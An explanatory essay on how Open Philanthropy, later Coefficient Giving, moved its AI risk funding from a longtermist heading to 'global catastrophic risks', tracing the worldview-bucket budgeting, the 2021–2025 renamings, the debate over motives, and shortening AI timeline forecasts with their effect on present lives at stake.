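# From longtermist cause to global catastrophic risk: how shorter timelines changed the classification of AI risk

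## Why AI risk was first filed under longtermism

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale, through accident, deliberate misuse, or people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Philanthropists began substantial efforts to reduce it in the mid-2010s, when the systems they worried about did not exist and some prominent researchers thought they might be centuries away. Donors had to explain why their money should not go to malaria nets instead. The usual explanation was longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in the strong version, the overriding one.

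Open Philanthropy, among the largest funders of work on AI risk, budgeted according to that explanation and kept AI under the longtermist heading until 2023, when it began to rename the portfolio. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy for years and wrote most of the essays that set out its reasoning. The organization began inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs, according to an editor's note on Karnofsky's *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012), and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, put its giving at over $100 million a year. By about 2022 the total since 2014 had reached $1.5 billion, according to Devex's *3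 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving*.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt over the next two centuries. A pandemic that killed everyone would be both.

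A donor who counts only people now alive would consider the pandemic with survivors about half as bad as extinction. A longtermist would consider extinction incomparably worse, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

Near-termism is the older label for giving meant to help people or animals alive now or soon. Open Philanthropy used the label for the part of its budget that did not depend on the longtermist argument.

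### Worldviews and buckets

By 2016 Open Philanthropy was weighing causes that it could not measure on one scale. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016) illustrates the difficulty by comparing bed nets with campaigns against caged eggs. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the cage-free campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a cent buys the equivalent of one hen-year. The campaigns then do about 10,000 times as much good as the nets if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, and no good if it counts for nothing. The two charities are roughly equal only within a narrow range of moral weights, and donors cannot learn which weight is right from more research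 on cages or nets.

Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that together favour a certain kind of giving. These include moral assumptions, beliefs about facts, and beliefs about method, such as how far to trust a calculation whose inputs are mostly guesses. Worldview diversification means dividing money among several plausible worldviews instead of giving it all to the one judged best.

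One argument for dividing money among worldviews is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that in small fields such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. If nine worldviews each offer one unit of good for a given sum and a tenth offers five, a donor who gives that sum to each gets 14 units. A donor who gives all the money to the tenth gets only 10. As Karnofsky conceded, the argument fails if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better than the rest, and longtermism may offer such opportunities.

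His other arguments do not have this weakness. He imagined people with irreconcilable values bargaining before any of them knew who would become rich. They would probably agree that the rich person should support everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. That person would lose perhaps half of what the money could have achieved, and the others would gain far more. He also argued on practical grounds that a funder with staff in several fields can change direction when it changes its mind, and that a funder making many long-shot bets learns more from its record than a funder making one.

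In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) turned the idea into a budget plan. Using a single measure of good per dollar would in practice send nearly all the money to one worldview, so he proposed dividing the money into buckets, one for each worldview. A grant would have to do more good per dollar than the last dollar spent in its bucket, as measured by that bucket's worldview. The buckets reflected two moral questions, how much animals count and how much future generations count. People who disagree about animals tend to agree on what would help the long-term future, so there were three main buckets rather than four.

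| Bucket | What it valued | What it funded |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | Better odds of a good long-term outcome for civilization | AI risk; biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| Near-termist, human-centred | Improvements in human lives over a shorter period | GiveWell's recommended charities; attempts to eradicate malaria |
| Near-termist, animal-inclusive | Improvements over a similar period, with significant weight on animals | Farm animal welfare, including campaigns against cages |

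In the update, Open Philanthropy expected at least half of all available capital to go to longtermist work. It also planned to reserve about 10% for what it called straightforward charity, which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations and came to $75 million for 2017. It wanted at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work, mostly for practical reasons such as gaining experience. The donors behind Good Ventures kept the final decision on these allocations.

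Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the same three buckets in 80,000 Hours' January 2021 interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.) By her account, near-termist staff also cared about future people, and they funded Target Malaria, an ambitious project to eradicate the disease, partly for the sake of people not yet born. But they declined to follow one philosophical argument until it displaced every other goal. Cotra likened that argument to a train going to "crazy town", which near-termists get off before the last stops. Longtermists bet on careful philosophy, while near-termists worked more like economists, going through hundreds of possible causes and calculating the lives improved per dollar.

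Near-termist and longtermist staff measured value in different units. Near-termist staff could compare grants by years of healthy life. For the longtermist side, Cotra estimated that a large programme of research into faster responses to new diseases would cost about $200 trillion per world saved, meaning that some billions of dollars would buy a very small reduction in the chance of losing everything. Work on AI risk looked more cost-effective. Open Philanthropy funded both because it expected the last dollar spent on AI to do less good than the same dollar spent on biosecurity.

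### The argument that put AI in the longtermist bucket

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. It was concerned about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance that it would arrive within twenty years at 10% or more, and called that estimate moderately robust. He was highly confident only that the chance was "at least 1%".

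Karnofsky acknowledged that his evidence was thin. Surveys of AI researchers were compatible with his estimate, but he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff, and trends in computing provided little evidence. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who were fairly junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and he did not expect an account based on undocumented conversations to convince many readers. His companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away" and that work on such a distant technology could easily prove futile. He also did not think the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was high.

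Each of these doubts lowers the expected value of a grant. The technology may not come for a century, it may do no catastrophic harm when it comes, and a grant made decades earlier may fail to prevent any harm it does. A donor who multiplies these chances together gets a small number, so the stakes must be very large for a grant on AI risk to do more expected good than one for bed nets. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that the size of the transformation more than made up for a 10% chance that AI would matter within twenty years. Longtermists made the stakes far larger by counting the people who might live in the future.

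*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the classic statement of that step. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilization could sustain 10¹⁰ people around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. A bolder estimate includes people who exist as computer simulations. It assumes 10⁴² operations per second from each star and 10¹⁷ for each human brain, which gives about 10³⁸ lives a century, or 10²⁹ a second.

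Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, even though figures like these seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now could speed up or delay settlement by years or decades at most, so never settling them would be much worse than settling them late. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He writes that for a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, morality simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

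The result depends heavily on counting people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, and the strictest version counts only those already alive. Bostrom reckoned that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life in all. He placed that loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes extinction a very important concern without making it the only one. (He added that if some people now alive might survive to enjoy a settled galaxy, a person-affecting utilitarian would have reason to want speed as well as safety.)

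Suppose a grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. For people alive when Bostrom wrote, that is worth 240 years of life, which bed nets would buy for $24,000 at GiveWell's 2016 price. If we also count future people, using Bostrom's cautious figure of 10²³ and assuming that humanity would settle the supercluster if it survived, the same grant is worth a hundred trillion lives. Dividing that by a million to allow for doubt still leaves a hundred million lives, so the weak evidence about AI hardly affects the ranking.

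The argument needs a future that becomes safe as well as large. Cotra pointed out that if humanity stayed on Earth and kept facing the same dangers, surviving this century would leave it exposed to them in the next, and the benefit of reducing risk today would not last. She also found that this kind of reasoning can weaken the longtermist case. If a vast future civilization spent even 0.1% of its resources simulating worlds like ours, most people with experiences like ours would be living in simulations, and the future would outweigh the present by a factor of a thousand at most. Cotra still expected to spend most of her effort on existential risk, but she became more sympathetic to people who found the original argument too strange to act on.

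Karnofsky's intuitions ran against giving great weight to people who would otherwise never exist. But in the 2018 update for Open Philanthropy, he put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would eventually decide preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times what a count of present lives implies. Because of that chance, and because other donors neglected the field, he recommended a very large longtermist share even though he did not hold the longtermist view of population ethics himself.

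The expected date of transformative AI already mattered to this reasoning. Karnofsky considered a twenty-year window urgent by philanthropic standards, and wrote that without it AI would still be a focus area but a lower priority. In 2018 he used the same possibility to argue for a bigger longtermist bucket. He reasoned that if transformative AI was coming, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long run, and people with different worldviews might have agreed in advance to move money towards longtermists at such a time. Cotra made her own forecast partly to inform that decision. She put the probability of transformative AI at 12–15% by 2036 and 70–80% by the end of the century, with a median of about 2055. At this stage, a nearer date strengthened the case for giving longtermism more of the budget, but AI stayed in the longtermist bucket.

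### Three meanings of "longtermist cause"

Calling something a "longtermist cause" can be a claim about morality, timing or evidence. The moral claim is that only the interests of future generations justify the spending. The timing claim is that the benefits arrive far in the future. The evidence claim is that the case for the cause rests on speculation, with no track record and little feedback along the way.

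A cause can fit one sense without fitting the others. Target Malaria would help people born decades from now, but the case for it does not depend on benefits to them. Cotra gave the example of improving vaccine manufacturing capacity, which a longtermist might fund to prevent a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. A funder can watch that capacity grow and rely on established experts, so the grant is longtermist in purpose without being especially speculative. She contrasted it with paying people with no record in the field to take machine learning degrees in the hope that they would go into AI safety research. In that case, there were no experts to defer to and the results would be hard to see.

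Around 2018, AI risk clearly fitted the evidence sense. Karnofsky had said that Open Philanthropy's work on it would more likely than not have no impact. He also used AI as an example when explaining why Open Philanthropy reserved money for straightforward charity. He would have been uncomfortable giving nothing to proven ways of helping the poor in order to save money for such speculative projects.

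AI risk also fit the timing sense of longtermism, though less securely. A 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years left most of the probability for later, and a wait of a century was quite plausible. That is remote by the ordinary standards of charity. But the 2018 update for Open Philanthropy suggested that a near-termist might count any good observable, in principle, within about 50 years. Cotra's median of 2055 falls inside that period, so AI was already close to qualifying as near-term by one of the funder's own definitions.

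The moral sense of longtermism fitted how Open Philanthropy budgeted. The organization judged AI grants by their effect on the long-term prospects of civilization and justified the size of its longtermist bucket by the value of future generations. In an update for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky also wrote that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk "could be justified by its benefits for the current generation alone". He called it a distinct possibility that some of this work would pass the near-termist, human-centred test, but Open Philanthropy kept AI in the longtermist bucket.

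## How the longtermist portfolio came to be called global catastrophic risks

Open Philanthropy first classified its work on AI risk under "global catastrophic risks", a name that doesn't mention future generations. In early 2015, while it was still part of GiveWell, it was looking for causes in this category and in US policy. Among the catastrophic risks, it put biosecurity first, followed by geoengineering, geomagnetic storms, artificial intelligence and some problems common to several risks. To rank high, a risk had to threaten massive disruption to civilization within the next century, and there had to be useful preparation that nobody else was funding. A donor who cared only about people alive at the time, and perhaps their grandchildren, could have accepted the whole list.

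Open Philanthropy began using "longtermism" as the heading after it started dividing its budget by worldview. In 2023 it returned to the older name, "global catastrophic risks", in one of several changes over four years.

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Near-termist portfolio | Global Health and Wellbeing |
| Between spring and 29 September 2023 | Longtermism portfolio | Global Catastrophic Risks |
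| Between spring and 29 September 2023 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| 15 October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Navigating Transformative AI |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |

### "Near-termist" goes first

In mid-2021 Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger, one of its co-founders, to run the organization jointly with Karnofsky. Berger took charge of the near-termist causes, which were renamed "Global Health and Wellbeing." In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky explained that the new name referred to the outcomes the staff were working toward, while the old one gave people the false impression that the staff did not value future generations.

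Karnofsky then listed the differences between the teams. Health and wellbeing staff gave more weight to evidence, precedent and track record, although they too backed long shots such as policy advocacy and scientific research. They expected recognizable results within about ten years, whereas some key premises of the longtermist work might not become clear for decades. When assessing a grant, health and wellbeing staff estimated how much it would improve health or wellbeing worldwide, while longtermist staff estimated how much it would raise the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future".

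Karnofsky kept the word "longtermist" for his own side, which covered AI, biosecurity and efforts to recruit people to safeguard the long-run future. For the next two years, this portfolio was named after a moral view, while the other was named after an outcome. Open Philanthropy also divided its support for effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. When it looked for someone to fund effective altruist projects in health and wellbeing, it explained that its existing programme for the movement judged grants "through the lens of longtermism".

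### The change of 2023

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did the Future Fund, through which FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major donor to work on AI risk and pandemics. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist funding commitments while it decided how selective to be now that the field had less money. Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, and still called the grants "longtermist" throughout. He added that staff would ideally measure a grant by its value for the long-run future, using the reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe as a rough proxy.

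Berger's annual review, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, which Open Philanthropy (2023) announced in its newsletter of 25 May, still used the term "Longtermism portfolio". The new name was in use by 29 September, when Open Philanthropy (2023) invited applications to its Global Catastrophic Risks teams. In a footnote, it identified Capacity Building as the former community-growth team. Open Philanthropy's jobs page described the whole group as "formerly known as the Longtermism team".

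Open Philanthropy staff gave an official explanation a few weeks later in *AMA* ("ask me anything"), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where they answered questions about the hiring round (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023). On 18 October, Tom Barnes asked why longtermism had become global catastrophic risks and what the change meant for strategy. Cotra, who by then led the work on technical AI safety, replied on 24 October that the new name reflected the fact that nobody needs a longtermist philosophical stance to work on AI risks or biological risks. She said staff had chosen it from a few contenders after a survey, and she did not think it implied any particular change of strategy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance, added that this part of Open Philanthropy had originally gone by the same name, and he linked to posts from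 2015 and 2018.

Open Philanthropy gave a somewhat different reason in a footnote to its annual review of 27 March 2024. It wrote that AI risk and biological risk "aren't only 'long-term' issues", because both could threaten the lives of many people in the near future.

Cotra's reason and the one in the footnote both support removing "longtermism" from the name, but Cotra's is moral, while the footnote's depends more on how soon the danger might come. Someone who expected transformative AI in forty years could agree with Cotra, since most of today's young adults would live to see it, but might hesitate to call it a near-term danger.

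Neither explanation mentions a change in forecasts. Open Philanthropy said that AI might threaten people soon, but not that it had recently begun to expect this sooner. It said the same of biological risk, which does not depend on when transformative AI arrives. Shorter AI timelines are therefore not its stated reason for the new name, though they make the stated reasons easier to accept. Elsewhere in the same review, Berger wrote that rapid advances had led him personally to expect more transformative outcomes from AI, but he gave this as a reason to put more money into catastrophic risks and did not connect it with the name.

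The test for grants changed along with the name, at least on paper. *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*, Open Philanthropy's later version of Karnofsky's comparison, no longer includes the old question about a long-lasting, positive future. Staff now ask roughly how much a grant "reduces the chance of a catastrophic event that endangers billions of people". The new question gives full weight to disasters from which humanity would fully recover, which counted for little under the old one.

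It is hard to tell whether this changed many decisions. When Karnofsky and his team leads ranked past grants in the winter of 2022–23, they relied on rough estimates and a good deal of intuition, so a change in the wording of the test might not have moved many grants up or down the list. Cotra said the name was not a sharp break from how the teams had been working. Health and wellbeing staff still give more weight to track record than staff working on global catastrophic risks do. Open Philanthropy had dropped the moral claim from its description of the portfolio but continued to treat the work as speculative.

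### Zabel's case for a different introduction

Claire Zabel, the program officer who led the longtermist community-growth team, had been arguing for a change of language since before FTX collapsed. In July 2022 she wrote a memo for people attending a retreat, which she published on 2 June 2023 as *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world* (Zabel 2023). A crux is a belief you couldn't give up without changing your conclusion. She offered the memo as her own hypothesis, not as Open Philanthropy's position.

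Zabel thought that her colleagues were straining to keep "effective altruist" or "longtermist" as the main label for people who shared their goals. Many of them had come to effective altruism first, then to arguments about the far future, and only then to AI. That route had made sense when existential risks seemed unlikely to arise soon, or at all, because few people would prioritize them without already caring about the far future. By 2022 many of the same people were mainly worried about a risk they thought was imminent, and someone with no interest in moral philosophy could share that worry.

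Zabel tested the old approach by imagining that she and her colleagues woke up with no memory of how they had reached their views, and then heard the arguments that existential risks might be close. She doubted that they would choose effective altruism and longtermism as the main way to recruit others, since newcomers would have to accept more than the conclusion requires. She thought it would be simpler to tell people that they and their loved ones might die because a small group was being reckless with technology.

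Zabel also listed what had changed over the previous decade. AI had advanced quickly and visibly, and more people with standing in the field were arguing for concern. COVID-19 had made it easier to imagine a man-made pandemic and had shown that respected institutions could cope badly. She thought political shocks such as Brexit and the war in Ukraine might also have helped by getting people used to sudden upheaval. When she published the memo in 2023, she added a note that progress in AI now seemed a stronger consideration than everything else on the list.

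Zabel predicted that if timelines began to seem very short, an introduction that started from effective altruism would look "increasingly convoluted and out of place", especially if there were warning shots and more prominent people were raising the alarm. She also objected to the term "longtermism" because it brings to mind sustainability and far-off concerns, which misleads people about a technology that may be imminent.

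Zabel took the drawbacks seriously, noting that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, and that she knew of relatively few whom the danger alone had drawn in. A commenter, OllieBase, suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and simply promoted the best charities, they might have taken much longer to notice AI. Zabel wanted to keep both terms but shift a moderate share of recruiting effort away from them for a few years and see what happened.

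She proposed leading with existential risk, but Open Philanthropy chose the wider category. The memo is therefore better evidence of why staff wanted to move away from "longtermism" than of why they chose "global catastrophic risks".

### The dispute over motives

Cotra's answer did not satisfy Barnes. On 27 November 2023, in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, he guessed that worries about public relations had driven the shift "almost entirely", though he said he was pretty uncertain (Barnes 2023). Over about six months he had noticed several organizations making the same move, and he cited Zabel's post, Open Philanthropy's renamed community team and his own conversations with people in the field. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had changed the title of its page "Safeguarding the long-term future" to "Reducing global catastrophic risks". Its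 researcher Michael Townsend denied that this was about image, saying that the new title could cover donors with different motives. Giving What We Can's Longtermism Fund had also become the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Much of Barnes's complaint was about honesty. Effective altruists had promoted longtermism loudly in 2022, when the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. About a year later they were close to disowning the word, and few had acknowledged or explained the change. Barnes thought it was somewhat deceptive to recruit people by talking about something else if the real motive was still the far future. He also objected that the new label leaves out some longtermist priorities, and he doubted that AI risk is the most cost-effective cause for someone who counts only present generations.

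Open Philanthropy had reason to think about its image, and a plainer name would have been attractive, but Berger did not link the renaming to the troubles he described in his March 2024 review. Barnes had no direct evidence of what the people who chose the name were thinking. In the review, Berger regretted not having objected to a grant for the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event space near Oxford that was easy to parody as an "effective altruist castle". He had not foreseen that the purchase would harm the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it. He also responded to journalists' questions about whether the funder had too much influence over AI policy.

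It is also uncertain whether the new name was good public relations. In a reply to Barnes, David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities said he knew of no study comparing the two ways of presenting the work, and that such tests often produce surprises. That weakens the charge only a little, since people often act on untested hunches about what the public will like.

In another reply, Stephen Clare suggested talking about care for future generations, a phrase he found warm and associated with environmentalism and indigenous traditions. A funder that disliked only the word "longtermism" could have chosen a name like that and kept the moral idea. Open Philanthropy chose "global catastrophic risks", which drops the idea too, and that fits Cotra's explanation better than Barnes's.

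A commenter named Vanessa objected to the phrase "public relations", which suggests that everyone doing the work is a longtermist and that the talk of catastrophe is for outsiders. Vanessa works on technical AI safety, is not a longtermist, and expected more such people to join. Vanessa saw the new language as a way to build a broader coalition. It could even include people who care mainly about their own family or country, because a disaster that killed almost everyone would kill most of any group. One researcher's views cannot show how common such views are. But if even some people in the field were not longtermists, the old label misdescribed them, and correcting it was not only public relations.

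A commenter called Arepo considered the earlier talk of existential risk more misleading than the new language. Arepo argued that advocates had told people AI might kill them and everyone they knew, while taking seriously only catastrophes that left almost no one alive. A reader moved by that appeal would presumably also care about a disaster that killed half of humanity, which Open Philanthropy's new test for grants does count.

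The simplest explanation is that staff wanted an accurate label, and the 2021 change supports this. Open Philanthropy dropped "near-termist" because the word misrepresented the people it described, and did so more than a year before FTX collapsed. Cotra dropped "longtermism" for much the same reason. But this doesn't explain why the longtermist portfolio was not renamed until later. Karnofsky could have renamed both portfolios in 2021, since he had already acknowledged in 2018 that benefits to people alive today might justify some of the work.

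Several things had changed by 2023, including Open Philanthropy's leadership. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced on 27 July that he was stepping down as co-CEO to work only on AI. Berger, who had made his career there on the health and wellbeing side, now ran both portfolios. That may have made it easier to drop the longtermist label, which Karnofsky had kept, but Karnofsky's announcement did not mention the portfolio's name, and the timing could be a coincidence.

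The best evidence that timelines mattered is Zabel's reply to Barnes on 29 November 2023. She wrote that public relations was not her main concern and that she had drafted her memo in the summer of 2022. Since then, further updates towards shorter AI timelines had "moved me substantially" towards "GCR" and away from "longtermism". She explained that the people she had in mind were mostly trying to interest others in catastrophic risks, or in AI specifically, and were using less precise words out of habit. As AI came to seem closer, more of them wanted to talk about the danger itself, and it made less sense to begin with the far future.

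The date of the draft supports her account, because in July 2022 FTX was still solvent and MacAskill's book had not come out. The reputational damage of that winter cannot have given her the idea, although it may have affected her decision to publish the following June. Her testimony is limited, though. She led one of the renamed teams, but she said only which term she preferred, not how Open Philanthropy reached its decision. Cotra, a forecaster, was better placed than most to bring up timelines, but she did not mention them when Barnes asked about the name.

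Barnes's "almost entirely" therefore looks too strong. More likely, some staff already thought the label inaccurate, and both the approach of advanced AI and the troubles of effective altruism made it more awkward to keep. The evidence that AI timelines influenced the decision comes from one well-placed person, and the evidence that public relations did is circumstantial. Nobody has published enough about the decision to say how much either contributed.

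### New names in 2025

On 15 October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", and openly gave public perception as one reason (*AI Program Update*, 2025). Most of the programme's grants went to reducing risk, so some people had concluded that the funder opposed AI, or technological progress in general, and it wanted to correct them. It also wanted a name that covered work on the benefits of AI, which it thought might include some of the most promising opportunities for a philanthropist. Two lesser reasons were that the new name was shorter and that it described what Open Philanthropy supported instead of what it opposed.

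In both 2021 and 2025, Open Philanthropy changed a name because people were drawing false conclusions from it, which bears on the argument about 2023. That concern is about both public relations and accuracy, so anyone who suspects a public relations motive will always be able to find one in such a decision.

The programme's priorities stayed the same. The vast majority of its money still went to reducing catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy justified this by arguing that markets neglect such work, competition gives companies reasons to underinvest in safety, and governments and civil society had responded slowly. These reasons would hold even for a donor who gave no weight to future generations. In a companion post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about losing control of AI, Open Philanthropy added that its view of that danger had not changed and that it still found human extinction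 "scarily plausible". But it did not believe that loss of control outweighed every other risk and benefit. It was also interested in "better futures", meaning work to reach the best outcomes as well as to avoid the worst.

A month later, on 18 November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its own change of name. It explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the new name better suited a funder and adviser that worked with many donors. It had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had already directed more than twice that amount in 2025. Another reason, it wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, was that journalists had mistaken it for part of OpenAI and potential grantees had confused it with the Open Society Foundations.

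The former focus areas became funds that outside donors could support separately. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund covered AI safety. The work of the Capacity Building programme, formerly the longtermist community-growth team, was split between that fund and a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund for projects that cut across several risks. The team stayed together. Coefficient Giving accepted that donors might divide the money differently from the way it would consider ideal. A donor can now fund AI safety without supporting work on pandemics or taking a position on future generations.

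Staff kept the name "global catastrophic risks" for the team that covers both AI and biosecurity. On the day of the announcement, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) were advertising in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* for chiefs of staff to help run the team, which they expected to make well over $500 million in grants that year.

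## How a nearer date moves the stakes onto people now alive

Zabel gave shorter timelines as a reason to talk about catastrophe instead of the far future. The strength of that reason depends on how much worse an early catastrophe would be than a late one for people alive today. Estimating this requires a forecast of the date and a calculation based on how long people live.

### How far the forecasts moved

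Cotra made her first forecast in 2020. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she explained that she counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling in two and a half years instead of 25. Her median date of about 2055 was 35 years away when she made the forecast. Her model estimated when someone could first afford to train such a system, and building it and putting it to work would take longer.

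In 2022 she brought her median date for transformative AI forward to 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 12–15% to 35%. She was forecasting the same event but had changed her mind about what would bring it about. In 2020 she had thought AI would need to do almost everything a scientist can do at a computer. Two years later she thought automating most AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could then take over the rest of science.

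In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, Cotra's best guess was that AI would outperform the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely, from virology to software engineering, by the early 2030s. This is a different milestone from the one in her 2020 forecast, because such a system would not immediately speed up growth tenfold. But she thought it could be running robots and chip factories within a year or two, so most of the twenty-year shift remains after allowing for the difference.

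Forecasters' estimates also differ from one another by more than Cotra's own have changed. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion on LessWrong, three forecasters estimated how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the fully remote jobs that already existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was working at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Cotra 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch 40.

Coefficient Giving, Cotra's former employer, has moved in the same direction. In a hiring notice in spring 2026, it wrote that timelines to transformative AI appeared to be shortening and that there were "quite plausibly only a few years" left for the work of making it go well. It gave no probability or definition, and it was trying to attract applicants. But one of the teams it was hiring for was called Short Timelines Special Projects, so it was also organizing staff around the possibility.

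METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it had doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizon grows tenfold in a year at the newer pace, compared with a little more than threefold at the older one.

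Even people who follow these measurements closely have had trouble predicting them. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had joined METR, and one model had already scored about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January guess much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. The November figure is closer to her January guess, but it is not directly comparable because METR had moved to new and harder tasks by then.

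Predicting a date for transformative AI from a time horizon requires two further assumptions, about how long a horizon would be enough and how well success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. Ramez Naam disputes the second in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. Measured by the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had recorded in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

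The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can therefore hide uneven progress. The doubling time itself seems solid. It changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people.

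These objections are good reasons to distrust any particular year, but weaker reasons to expect forecasts to move back towards 2055, because recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

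An early date for an AI capability does not imply an early catastrophe, however. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean by "timelines", including the arrival of a particular capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on an early stage. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Someone could accept that date and still think that a catastrophe was decades away or would never come.

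### The arithmetic of present lives

For a donor who counts only people already alive, the calculation has three terms:

present lives saved = cut in the probability of catastrophe × people now alive × share of them still alive at the date

The number of years of life lost is the result multiplied by the average number of years those survivors would otherwise have had left. The relevant date is the date of the deaths, which may be well after the arrival of the AI that causes them.

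Suppose a programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. The table shows what that reduction is worth if the catastrophe is five, 15 or 50 years away. It assumes 8.3 billion people, with ages and death rates close to those in recent United Nations estimates, and no further fall in death rates. The results are rounded.

| Years until the catastrophe | Share of today's people still alive | Average years they would have left | Present lives saved | Years of life saved |
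|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 42 | 80 million | 3.3 billion |
| 15 | 87% | 36 | 72 million | 2.6 billion |
| 50 | 44% | 18 | 36 million | 0.65 billion |

Moving the catastrophe from 50 years away to five slightly more than doubles the number of people now alive whose lives are at stake. It multiplies the years of life at stake by about five, because those still alive in 50 years will be today's children and young adults, who will be old by then. Moving it from 15 years to five makes little difference to either number. If medicine keeps improving, more people will live to see the later date and the differences will be smaller.

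The same method gives a rough estimate of how Cotra's revised forecast changes the stakes. Her median date was 35 years away in 2020 and is about five years away now. About 64% of people survive 35 years, so if catastrophe came at the median date, her revision would raise the number of present lives at stake by half and multiply the years of life at stake by about two and a half.

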